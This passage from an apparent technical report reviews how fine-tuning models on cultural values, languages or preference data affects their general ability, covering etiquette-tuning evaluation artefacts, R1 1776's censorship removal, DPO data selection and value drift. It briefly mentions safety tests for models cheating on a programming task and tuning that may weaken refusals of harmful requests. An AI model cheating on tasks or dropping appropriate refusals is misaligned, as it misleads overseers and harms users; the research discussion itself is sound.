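The training data differ in their use of the answer marker that the script looks for. Adilazuarda and colleagues formatted each survey example as a question followed by that marker. They put the etiquette examples under headings such as background, story and explanation, with no answer marker, and the Wikipedia text under a description heading. Six passes over a few dozen stories could easily teach a model to continue any prompt with more narrative. Adding survey examples would keep the model giving a short answer after the marker, which fits the finding that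 unreadable answers disappeared in every mixture.

By a rough calculation, the change of format alone could account for about 20 of the 26 points Llama lost. Suppose the etiquette-trained model had lost no knowledge and got 45% of its readable answers right, while the script filled in "A" for the 72% it could not read. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters and F1 is averaged over them, the score would be about 25, compared with the reported 19.63. The remaining drop could be a real loss, a side effect of averaging over ten adapters, or both.

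The same calculation works less well for Gemma. If Gemma had also got 45% of its readable answers right, it would have scored about 20. It scored 8.07, less than the 10 points a program would get by always answering "A". Either Gemma's readable answers had also become much worse, or the script treated unreadable answers differently from the published listing.

The mixtures are stronger evidence than either calculation. Llama scored 19.63 after training on the etiquette stories alone and 50.43 after training on the same stories mixed with opinions about family and politics. If the stories had erased its knowledge of chemistry, adding those opinions could not have restored it. Gemma's score rose in the same way, from 8.07 to 55.19. The most natural reading is that the models still had the knowledge but the test failed to measure it.

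The gains are suspect for the same reason. Gemma scored 45.31 after survey tuning and 64.94 after training on all three sources, with no unreadable answers in either case. Articles on German culture don't teach a model chemistry, so the extra text more likely changed how well it handled multiple-choice questions. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the combined data restored or protected facts, which is what Adilazuarda and colleagues suggest.

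Wikipedia training is the only unresolved case. After Wikipedia training alone, Qwen scored 10 points lower than after survey tuning, and Gemma scored 8.23. Adilazuarda and colleagues don't list the share of unreadable answers for those runs. The Wikipedia text also had no answer marker, so the models most likely lost the habit of answering, but some real forgetting would be hardest to detect in these results.

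The loss is still real. A ministry that installed the etiquette-trained Llama would have a model that ignores the requested format most of the time, and a user would rightly call it broken. The Basque experiments of Elhady and colleagues also ended in the loss of a skill, in-context learning. But the remedy differs. The developers fixed the etiquette-trained model by adding a few hundred question-and-answer examples to the training data, which costs very little.

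### What the tuning bought

A cost means little without knowing what the model gained in exchange. Adilazuarda and colleagues wanted each adapter to be the best one for its own culture, and they designed C-DIST to measure this. They tested every adapter on every culture's texts and put the F1 scores in a grid $M$, where $M_{i,j}$ is the score of the adapter for culture $i$ on the texts of culture $j$. With $n$ cultures,

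$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

Each term in C-DIST is the home adapter's score on a culture's texts divided by the best score any adapter achieved on them. This stops a culture with easy texts from dominating the average. If every home adapter scores best on its own culture's texts, C-DIST is 1.

After survey tuning, Llama's C-DIST was 0.76. The Spanish adapter did best on the texts of eight of the ten cultures, including Arabic, Bengali and Turkish. On Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter reached only 42% of the Spanish adapter's score. Adding etiquette stories to the survey answers raised Llama's C-DIST to 0.89 and raised Gemma's and Qwen's by 0.02 each. Adding all the data lowered C-DIST for Gemma and Qwen and left Llama's at its starting value.

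A high C-DIST can mean that adapters match their cultures or that they barely differ from one another. If training changed nothing and all ten adapters behaved identically, every home adapter would tie for best and C-DIST would be exactly 1. Qwen's high values, between 0.86 and 0.94, could therefore have either cause. Its scores on offensive texts went only from 49.13 before tuning to 48.49 after survey tuning, which suggests that its adapters barely differed. If so, Qwen's small loss isn't evidence that a model's values can be changed with little loss.

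Survey tuning didn't help Llama on this test either. Its score on offensive texts fell from 30.00 to 27.98. With etiquette stories added, the score rose to 40.94, but the share of unreadable answers also fell, from 21.2% before tuning to 8.9%. Adilazuarda and colleagues warn that survey tuning mostly improved the models' general ability to follow instructions, and not necessarily their grasp of cultural values.

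Judging whether a tweet is offensive is also fairly different from taking a position on divorce or the role of religion in politics. Adilazuarda and colleagues don't report how the tuned models answered the survey's own questions, so their experiment can't show how the size of a value change relates to the size of a loss in ability. The argument that lost ability limits value change depends on that relation.

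### A measured change in values, with ability left out

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 7 September 2026) carefully measures a change in the model's answers but doesn't test its general ability. Czolgowski and Iyasele use "side effects" to mean effects on how the model answers for other groups of people.

They used one survey question, which asks respondents to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. From the survey's records they built 63 profiles by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. A profile might be an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They gave each profile to a model 100 times and compared the spread of its answers with the spread among real respondents who fit the profile.

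Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of reshuffling needed to turn one spread of answers into the other. On a ten-point scale,

$$\hat{W}_1 = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\right|$$

where $F_P(k)$ is the share of people who answered $k$ or lower and $F_Q(k)$ is the same share for the model. The result is 0 when the two match exactly and 1 when every person answers 1 and the model always answers 10.

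The starting models' answers were far from those of real respondents. For the American man just described, 37% of real respondents chose 10, while Bielik-11B, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, answered 5 about 90% of the time. The worst match was between Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, and Chinese respondents. About half of the Chinese respondents chose 1, while Qwen usually answered 7 or 8.

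Czolgowski and Iyasele then used LoRA to tune Bielik and Qwen on the five profiles each model matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They trained on each group's most common answers to non-religious questions and held back the question about God, so an improvement on it couldn't come from memorizing the answer. Training on a single chip took 13.6 minutes for Bielik, with 1,180 training pairs, and 4.9 minutes for Qwen, with 1,003.

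Bielik moved closer to all five target groups, and its distance from them shrank by 16.8% on average. Qwen's average distance grew by 13.9%, and it moved further from four of its five targets. Its answers for elderly Chinese men moved even further towards calling God important. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen's smaller size or its earlier tuning by Alibaba may have interfered, but acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

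Bielik improved on some groups but got worse on others. Its distance from Chinese profiles grew by 50.2% on average and increased for 20 of the 23. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, it grew by 251%. Its distance from Slovak profiles fell by 10.4%, probably because Slovak answers to this question resemble American ones. The tuning apparently pushed all of Bielik's answers towards higher numbers, whichever group it was meant to represent. Averaged over all 58 groups outside the training set, the change was not statistically significant, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

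The spillover affected the model's answers for the home country as well as for other countries, so it could matter even to a government interested only in its own citizens. Of the 12 American profiles that Czolgowski and Iyasele had not used in training, six improved and six got worse.

They state that LoRA preserves a model's general capabilities, citing an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which training on publicly written principles left the MMLU score within 0.1% of its starting value. They did not run such a test on Bielik or Qwen. The closest evidence is that both tuned models returned a valid number from 1 to 10 on all 12,600 queries. This rules out the kind of breakdown that etiquette stories caused in Llama, at least for the type of question the models had just been trained to answer, but it doesn't measure their mathematics or their Polish and Chinese.

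### R1 1776 and the censored topics

R1 1776 is the largest model with published scores from before and after such tuning. Both the model and the scores come from Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. R1 1776 is based on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On topics that China censors, DeepSeek-R1 avoided the question or, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, replied with approved Communist Party messaging. Perplexity retrained it to answer such questions and released the result, which Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language page *R1 1776の知能、性能、料金の分析* dates to 18 February 2025. R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time.

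*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Perplexity's method. Human experts listed about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity then built a multilingual classifier to detect text about these topics and used it to select 40,000 prompts. For each prompt, the team produced a factual answer that included reasoning steps in R1's usual style, then fine-tuned R1 on the resulting pairs.

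To test the change, Perplexity gave several models about 1,000 prompts on frequently censored topics, and human and AI judges rated the answers. They judged about 85% of the original R1's answers to be censored, and none of R1 1776's. The rate was also 0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 73% for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same Chinese company as R1.

General ability barely changed in Perplexity's figures. The two versions of R1 differed by a few tenths of a percentage point on MMLU, on a reading test called DROP and on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The biggest gap was on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, where the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%. With only 30 problems in the competition, that is a difference of about a third of a problem. Perplexity concludes in its model card, *R1 1776*, that removing the censorship had "no impact on its core reasoning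 capabilities".

All of these numbers are Perplexity's own claims. The company chose the topics, wrote the training answers, assembled the test prompts and ran the benchmarks, and the DeepLearning.AI item reports the results without testing them. The 0% figure depends on judges whose instructions the item doesn't describe and on prompts about the same kind of topic as the training data. The benchmark results are easier to check because MMLU and the mathematics tests are public, and anyone who can run the downloaded model could repeat them.

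If the figures are right, the form of the training data may be part of the reason. Perplexity's answers imitated R1's own way of reasoning, so the tuning did not need to change the habits that the mathematics scores depend on. Llama's etiquette stories did not imitate its way of reasoning, so they could disturb those habits. R1 may also have already learned many of the withheld facts, in which case the tuning mainly had to make it state them. That is probably easier than giving a model a new position on a question such as the place of religion in public life.

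Reading and mathematics tests would also miss some losses. Value tuning by Chen and colleagues barely changed their larger model's general competence but sharply lowered its safety score. Perplexity trained R1 to stop deflecting one class of question, which could plausibly make it more likely to answer other questions it should refuse. None of the four named benchmarks would detect that change.

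## Does the amount of data explain the difference?

The amount of training data is the simplest explanation for why language training and value tuning affect a model differently. If models forget in proportion to how much new text they process, language training should cause nearly all the forgetting.

Language training certainly uses far more data than value tuning. The Basque runs of Elhady and colleagues lasted 10,000 steps. At 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, that is about 10.5 billion tokens, or a little over two passes through the Basque corpus. If value tuning makes three passes over a set of 9,453 answer pairs, and we assume 300 tokens per answer, it processes about 17 million tokens counting both answers in each pair, or roughly 600 times fewer.

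The Basque-only run lowered Llama 2 7B's score on Copain, the pattern-completion test, by 24.6 points. If forgetting were proportional to the number of training tokens, a run 600 times smaller would lower the score by 0.04 points, which no test could detect.

But the Basque experiments don't follow that rule. The mixed run, which included English, processed as many tokens as the Basque-only run and lost only 1.2 points on Copain. The Basque-only model moved further from its starting weights in 10 steps, or about 10.5 million tokens, than the mixed model did in its whole run. That is fewer tokens than in the value-tuning example.

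### A smaller dataset that did more damage

In an older study, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues compared the two data volumes directly. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, each in two ways. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or web pages about mathematics. For instruction tuning, they used questions with answers, 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics, and repeated them for up to 16 passes. They then measured how much of its earlier ability the model retained.

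| Training data (all weights trained) | Tokens processed | Retention score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Python code | 20 billion | 0.545 |
| Programming questions and answers | at most 1.17 billion | 0.414 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 16 billion | 0.613 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 1.6 billion | 0.559 |

In both subjects, training on the smaller dataset lowered the model's score more. The model scored 0.414 after training on programming questions and 0.545 after training on raw code, although it had processed at least 17 times as many tokens of code.

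The retention score is the average of three English multiple-choice tests. The model must pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene in HellaSwag, the noun a pronoun refers to in WinoGrande, and the answer to a school science question in ARC-Challenge. Guessing would score about 0.25 on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge and 0.5 on WinoGrande, or 0.33 on average, so a model at 0.414 has little left of these skills. All three tests are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, so a model that had only stopped answering in the right format, like the Llama tuned on etiquette stories, would not fail them for that reason.

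The study refutes a general rule that training on more tokens causes more forgetting, but a government can't use it to estimate either cost of localization. The training data were code and mathematics, not languages or values, and the score doesn't cover knowledge of history, translation or long reasoning.

Biderman and colleagues found that forgetting tends to get worse as training on the same data continues, so volume matters when other conditions stay the same. But other differences between datasets mattered more. Raw code and raw mathematics pages were similar in volume, yet the code caused more forgetting. The researchers point out that the mathematics pages consist largely of ordinary English sentences, so they were closer to Llama's original training data.

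Large losses from small datasets also occur in newer models. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) examined 14 combinations of model and training task, and in 13 of them the score on at least one general test collapsed. Tuning Qwen3.5-4B on medicine, for example, improved its medical answers but made it far less accurate in mathematics. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 points in general scores after supervised fine-tuning. The developers of these models trained them intensively for one skill, so the figures are probably a poor guide to the losses from a careful value-tuning run.

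### How far the weights move, and in which direction

A better account begins with the weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before the new training, $\Delta$ the change that the training makes to them, and $L_{\text{old}}$ the model's average error on the kind of text it learned from originally. If $\theta_0$ lies near a minimum of that error, a standard approximation gives

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0+\Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta = L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i \delta_i^2$$

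$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. In the version on the right, $\delta_i$ is the distance moved along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along it. A move of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 200 raises the error by 1. A move ten times as long in a direction with curvature 0.02 raises it by 0.01.

The number of tokens affects the formula only through $\Delta$, and the same number of tokens can produce very different changes. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, explain why for Adam, a common training algorithm that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. A weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps if successive steps push it the same way, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if they push it back and forth at random. After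 10,000 steps, the first distance is a hundred times the second. A sudden switch to an unfamiliar language probably pushes many weights in the same direction for a while, which would explain why the Basque-only model moved so far so early.

Repeated passes could work in a similar way. When a model trains on the same small dataset 16 times, each pass pushes the model toward the same changes until it fits the data closely, whereas fresh text pushes it toward slightly different changes each time.

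The formula holds only for small changes in the weights, so it may soon stop applying to a model that shifts abruptly. Developers usually stop pretraining before the model reaches a true minimum, which adds a term that can raise or lower the error. $H$ is also far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so researchers use rough approximations. Finally, a small rise in average error can accompany a large drop in a particular skill, as the perplexity and exam results in Basque showed.

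Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how well weight changes predict forgetting. Most of their comparison used a small image classifier that first learned two tasks and then trained further on one of them. The sum of the absolute weight changes explained 34% of the variation in forgetting on the other task. Weighting each change by its estimated importance to the old task, which is close to what the formula recommends, raised this to 58%. A measure that ignores the weights and looks only at outputs explained 96%:

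$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the tuned one, and the sum runs over the possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ from the new task. The result is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and large if the tuned model gives almost no probability to answers that were likely under the original. In language-model experiments with Qwen2.5 3B, the same measure explained 71%. The measure is a good predictor, but Shenfeld and colleagues admit they can't explain why a shift on the new task should harm unrelated abilities.

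The amount of data may not fully explain the difference, because how far training shifts a model's outputs also depends on what the training answers look like. Shenfeld and colleagues constructed correct labels that required the smallest possible shift in a classifier's outputs. Ordinary supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. In language models, training on the model's own successful answers also caused little forgetting, while training on outside answers caused much more. A preference method similar to DPO also used outside answers and caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Perplexity wrote the training answers for R1 1776 in R1's own style of reasoning, which may have limited forgetting.

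### Spare capacity and the learning rate

How much a model forgets also depends on how much of its capacity is already in use. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on English and then on Spanish. One model was pretrained on 20 tokens of text per weight, and another on 17,000. With a penalty for changing its earlier predictions, the first could improve its Spanish without losing English. The second had almost no spare capacity, so it lost some English with each gain in Spanish.

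Commercial open models fall between these extremes. If Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the 15.6 trillion tokens that Lu and colleagues give for Llama 3, it had about 1,950 tokens per weight. That figure doesn't directly measure its spare capacity, and the experiments used models with about 6 million weights, over a thousand times smaller. Still, the experiments give one reason why two countries could run identical training on different base models and get different losses.

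Varying the learning rate is another direct way to test whether the amount of data explains the difference. Marek and colleagues trained their English models on Spanish until all of them predicted Spanish equally well. Models trained at lower learning rates needed proportionally more steps, and so processed more Spanish, yet they forgot less English. The benefit of lowering the rate levelled off.

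LoRA trains fewer numbers than full training does, but that doesn't guarantee less forgetting. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA protected earlier abilities, most clearly for code, where its retention score after 20 billion tokens was 0.617 against 0.545 for full training. But when Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on 10 million tokens of mathematics, LoRA learned less and forgot more. A poor setting may explain their result, because they used the same low learning rate for every method, whereas Biderman and colleagues advise a rate about ten times higher for LoRA than for full training.

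### The alignment tax before and after data selection

Preference tuning shows the same mixture of causes. In an early study, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured its effects on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights. They had the model write several answers to each prompt, used a second model to score them for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained the first model on the best answer, and repeated the process. As the scores rose, translation and reading comprehension declined, while common-sense results improved at first and then declined too.

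They compared several remedies, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties for moving the weights. Almost nothing beat a simple average of the weights from before and after tuning:

$$\theta_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Lin and colleagues explain this by the features that the two sets of weights contribute, but the second-order formula suggests a simpler reason. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the model has moved only half as far from its original weights, so it suffers a quarter of the damage to its old abilities. If the error on the new task curves in the same way, with its lowest point at the tuned weights, the halfway model keeps three quarters of the improvement. Real models follow this pattern only roughly, but it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' success in averaging weights after legal training.

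Replay did less well in this setting. Lin and colleagues mixed in up to four times as much original pretraining text as tuning data, but averaging still gave better results on two of three tests. They say this is because even that much replay covered only about 0.01% of the data the model had learned from.

By August 2026, researchers had moved from studying remedies to studying the data itself. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 42,537 pairs of answers from a public harmlessness dataset. They trained all the weights for three passes over the data. They measured general ability as the average of five tests, which covered knowledge, instruction following, scientific reasoning, programming and school mathematics. They measured alignment by how often the model gave the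 preferred answer in a new pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Training data for harmlessness | General ability (start: 76.86) | Loss | Alignment (start: 45.25) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42,537 pairs | 71.44 | 5.42 | 53.92 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 75.78 | 1.08 | 52.25 | 7.00 |
| 5% chosen by Selective DPO | 71.45 | 5.41 | 55.78 | 10.53 |
| 5% chosen by Kim and colleagues | 75.93 | 0.93 | 56.07 | 10.82 |

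Training on all the data lowered the score by 5.42 points. The largest drop was in school mathematics, from 84.91 to 76.57. If answers averaged 300 tokens, the whole run would total about 77 million tokens. Krikri, the Greek model, was trained on 110 billion tokens, about 1,400 times as many, and lost roughly a point on its English knowledge test. The two losses were measured on different tests.

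Volume seems to have mattered within this dataset. Training on a random 5% of the pairs cut the loss by four fifths and kept most of the gain. With batches of 128 pairs, it also cut training from about 1,000 steps to about 50.

The last two rows compare methods that each used about 2,100 pairs and made similar alignment gains. Selective DPO, an earlier method that keeps the pairs auxiliary models find easiest to get right, reduced general ability almost six times as much as the method of Kim and colleagues. Their method also gave a larger alignment gain than the full dataset, with about a sixth of the loss in general ability. It clearly beat random selection in alignment, but its advantage in general ability was only 0.15 points, which could easily be noise.

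Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost less than Llama in all four comparisons. It lost 1.49 points with all the pairs and 0.13 with the selected 5%, and its alignment gains were 8.06 and 8.37, respectively.

### Why some answer pairs cost more than others

To see how pairs of the same size can do different damage, it helps to look at how DPO weighs them. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ with $m = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, where $h$, as before, is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The quantity $m$ thus measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer $y_w$ and away from the rejected answer $y_l$. The gradient, which determines how a pair changes the weights, is

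$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the directions in which the weights would have to move to make the preferred and the rejected answer more likely. At the start $m$ is zero for every pair, so $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is one half for every pair. DPO therefore gives a pair that the model already judges correctly the same initial weight as one that it judges wrongly.

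The setting $\beta$ determines how soon the pressure eases. The weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 when $\beta m$ reaches 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Kim and colleagues used, this requires the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one to rise about 22,000-fold. With $\beta = 0.5$, they need to rise only about 7.4-fold. These are odds for whole answers, so the change per token is much smaller. In Kim and colleagues' trials, a higher $\beta$ generally protected general ability, while a lower one favoured alignment.

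Kim and colleagues then asked what the model thought of each pair before training. They call this the reference margin:

$$\Delta p_{\text{ref}} = a(y_w) - a(y_l), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before tuning and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by $|y|$ stops long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. A margin near zero means the model gave both answers a similar likelihood per token. A large negative margin means it gave a much higher likelihood per token to the answer that the developer rejects.

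Overturning such a preference should be difficult, because training has to raise the probability of a very unlikely sequence of words above that of one the model produces naturally. For a single token with probability $p$, the pressure to raise its score is proportional to $1-p$, so it is near its maximum when $p$ is tiny. Kim and colleagues argue that the resulting weight change is large and disturbs what the model learned earlier.

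A large positive margin is also risky. The model already gives the developer's preferred answer a much higher probability than the rejected one, but DPO still makes the rejected answer less likely. This changes the weights but teaches the model almost nothing.

They tested the idea by sorting the pairs by risk into five groups of equal size and tuning a separate Llama on each. Tuning on the group with margins closest to zero lowered general ability by 0.08 points and raised alignment by 3.33. Tuning on the group with the most extreme margins lowered general ability by 3.48 points and raised alignment by only 1.75. Because the groups were the same size, the amount of data can't explain the difference.

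That test doesn't isolate the harm from overturning a preference, because the riskiest group could contain extreme margins of both signs. Kim and colleagues found positive margins more harmful, and their risk score for Llama gives them three times the weight of negative ones. So overturning a strong preference probably does more harm than settling a weak one, but it was not the most harmful kind of training in these data.

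A government that wants to change a model's position on, say, divorce needs the pairs on which the model strongly disagrees, so the developer can't drop them. Leaving out the pairs on which the model already agrees may barely reduce the change in values. However, Kim and colleagues studied helpfulness and harmlessness, and moral or religious positions may behave differently.

They also found that pairs with very unequal answer lengths caused more forgetting, up to 2.19 points for the most unequal fifth of pairs compared with 0.38 for the least unequal fifth. In such pairs, length can dominate $m$, so the model may learn to change the length of its answers more than to improve them. Vocabulary overlap with the general tests did not predict forgetting, although the pairs with the most overlap taught the model least. Distance from the original data therefore matters in some experiments, but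 counting shared words is a poor way to measure it.

### Erased or only suppressed?

All these losses are falls in test scores. A lower score can mean that the model has lost an ability, or that it still has the ability but no longer uses it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) summarises a relevant finding from *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024), that a different prompt can bring back abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Those abilities must still have been in the model.

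Luo and colleagues watched both kinds of loss develop. They pretrained a small model on English and French text, then continued on English alone. The model stopped producing French long before step 100. Its internal representations of French, the numbers it computes while reading, deteriorated only after about step 100, and the model could then no longer make much use of French context. When they put French back into the training, the model recovered it immediately before that point but far less readily afterwards. They got similar results with English and Turkish, which share much less structure than English and French.

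In a companion experiment with an artificial grammar, the time until the model stopped using the removed rules was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the time until it lost its internal representation of them was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Cutting the learning rate tenfold would thus delay suppression tenfold and erasure a hundredfold. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random noise in the weight updates, which keeps accumulating after the model's behaviour has settled. Penalizing changes from the original weights delayed or prevented this loss. They confirmed the gap between suppression and erasure in larger code models only in limited cases, so the exact rates may not apply to a national model.

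Palit and colleagues studied facts instead of languages. They listed facts that OLMo 2 1B, an open model, could already recall, then trained it on new facts about invented people with random employers and home cities. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. Recall then recovered, although the training included none of the old facts, and later declined slowly.

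Their explanation is that the new facts at first push all the old ones in one shared direction. In a simplified model, the internal state $h_a$ for an old fact $a$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B$$

where $\alpha$ is how much the questions about different facts resemble one another and $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error signal on the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on the particular old fact, so they all shift together. The model starts to favour the new kind of answer everywhere, but the differences between the old facts survive. Changes specific to each fact build up more slowly, and these do erase it.

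To check this in OLMo, Palit and colleagues removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When they trained the model on real products and their manufacturers instead, recall of the old facts never recovered by itself. The same edit restored most of it but also lowered recall of the new facts.

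*Spectral Unforgetting* reaches a different conclusion about where the damage lies. It links the few strongest directions of the weight change to the new skill and looks for the collateral damage elsewhere. The two results may describe different stages or kinds of training, since one concerns newly learned facts and the other concerns skills such as medical question answering. Both results indicate that a developer can undo part of the change without undoing all of it.

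The Basque-only run partly recovered on Copain without any English, which could be a sign that the old skill had been suppressed and the model regained access to it. But the model may instead have relearned the skill from Basque text, and the scores aren't enough to tell which happened.

Kim and colleagues measured only their tuned models' test performance, so the 5.42-point loss could also reflect skills that were either suppressed or erased. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which brief training on a few old examples reversed apparent forgetting. A developer could try the same on a value-tuned model. If its school mathematics recovered quickly, after far too few examples to teach the subject afresh, that would mean the tuning had suppressed the skill rather than erased it.

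## How far do small datasets move a model's values, and what holds them back?

The question of whether training has replaced something or only covered it up also applies to a model's values. After tuning, a model may give a new answer about divorce wherever the subject comes up, or only in the kind of question its developer tested. Researchers often call such changes shallow, but the word can mean four different things:

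- The shift is small, so most of the model's answers stay where they were.
- The shift is narrow and covers only the tested questions, not related ones.
- The shift is easy to undo, so further training brings back the old answers.
- The shift affects only the opening words, and the model's predictions for the rest of the answer hardly change.

A model can have any one of these weaknesses without the others. For example, it might shift far enough to oppose abortion in nine answers out of ten, but lose the new position after an hour of further training.

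### How to follow a position through training

The most detailed evidence on the size of the shift comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which tested models repeatedly during tuning to see when a position changed and by how much.

Their questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. They used GPT-4o to turn statements into questions, grouped the questions by subject and kept 11 topics on which people's values clearly differ, including abortion, immigration, religion and the death penalty. They took 50 questions on each topic, or 550 in total.

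The model answered every question five times, in up to 256 tokens. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Bhatia and colleagues used the probability that GPT-4o gave to each label and averaged it over all the answers on a topic:

$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_T,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big]$$

Here $T$ is the topic, $\mathcal{X}_T$ its questions, $y$ an answer from the model $\pi_\theta$, and $s$ one of the three stances. A model's value on immigration is three numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.2 for support, 0.7 for neutral and 0.1 for opposition. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 92% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

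Bhatia and colleagues calculated two quantities from these numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's probability between two points in training, $t$ and $t'$:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

Drift time is the fraction of training that passes before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.09 means that the stance had essentially finished moving after 9% of the run. The measure is informative only for large shifts, because if a stance hardly moves, even the first measurement may fall inside the interval and make the drift time short.

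### Supervised fine-tuning set the positions early

Bhatia and colleagues started from four untuned models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on two public datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that another OpenAI model wrote.

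On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's neutral probability by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The run lasted about 6,000 steps and the researchers saved a copy of the model every 500 steps, so the stance had moved by about the first copy, after some 64,000 conversations. Alpaca changed the same model's neutral probability by only 0.01 but raised its support for immigration by 0.15.

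The two datasets differ in the same way. Of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples took the supporting side. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach a position on immigration, but the models apparently picked one up while learning to answer.

In WildChat, "neutral" often meant that GPT-3.5 had declined to answer. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral conversations and classed 62% as refusals and 38% as balanced discussion. Part of the 0.38 rise may therefore come from the model learning to avoid the subject. Avoidance changes what users see, but it would not be enough for a government that wants its model to defend a particular view of immigration.

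These datasets are also large compared with the 500 survey examples Li and colleagues used. The result shows how quickly supervised fine-tuning can set a model's position, but not how few examples it needs.

Bhatia and colleagues report no decline in general ability on MMLU, HellaSwag and two other standard tests. They say this in a footnote that gives no scores, so a reader can't tell whether a loss of one or two points would have counted as a decline.

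Google DeepMind has seen a similar pattern in much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026, Engels and colleagues took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and applied Google's usual supervised fine-tuning, without the later stages such as reinforcement learning. They then compared the results with the released models.

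The two sets of models scored almost the same on tests of safety and conduct, which covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task. The team also compared the models' behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. It concludes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together produce most of Gemini's safety behaviour, but warns that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. The update is about safety, so it supports the findings on political and moral positions only by analogy.

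### Why ordinary preference data moved positions less

Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference optimization to their fine-tuned models, using three methods. They trained on 60,908 answer pairs from each of two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

One was DPO, which trains the model directly on the pairs. Another was proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method in which developers first train a second model to score answers. The main model then writes its own answers and learns to raise their scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The third was SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO that does not use a frozen copy of the starting model. It compares the average likelihood per token of the two answers and stops widening the gap once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

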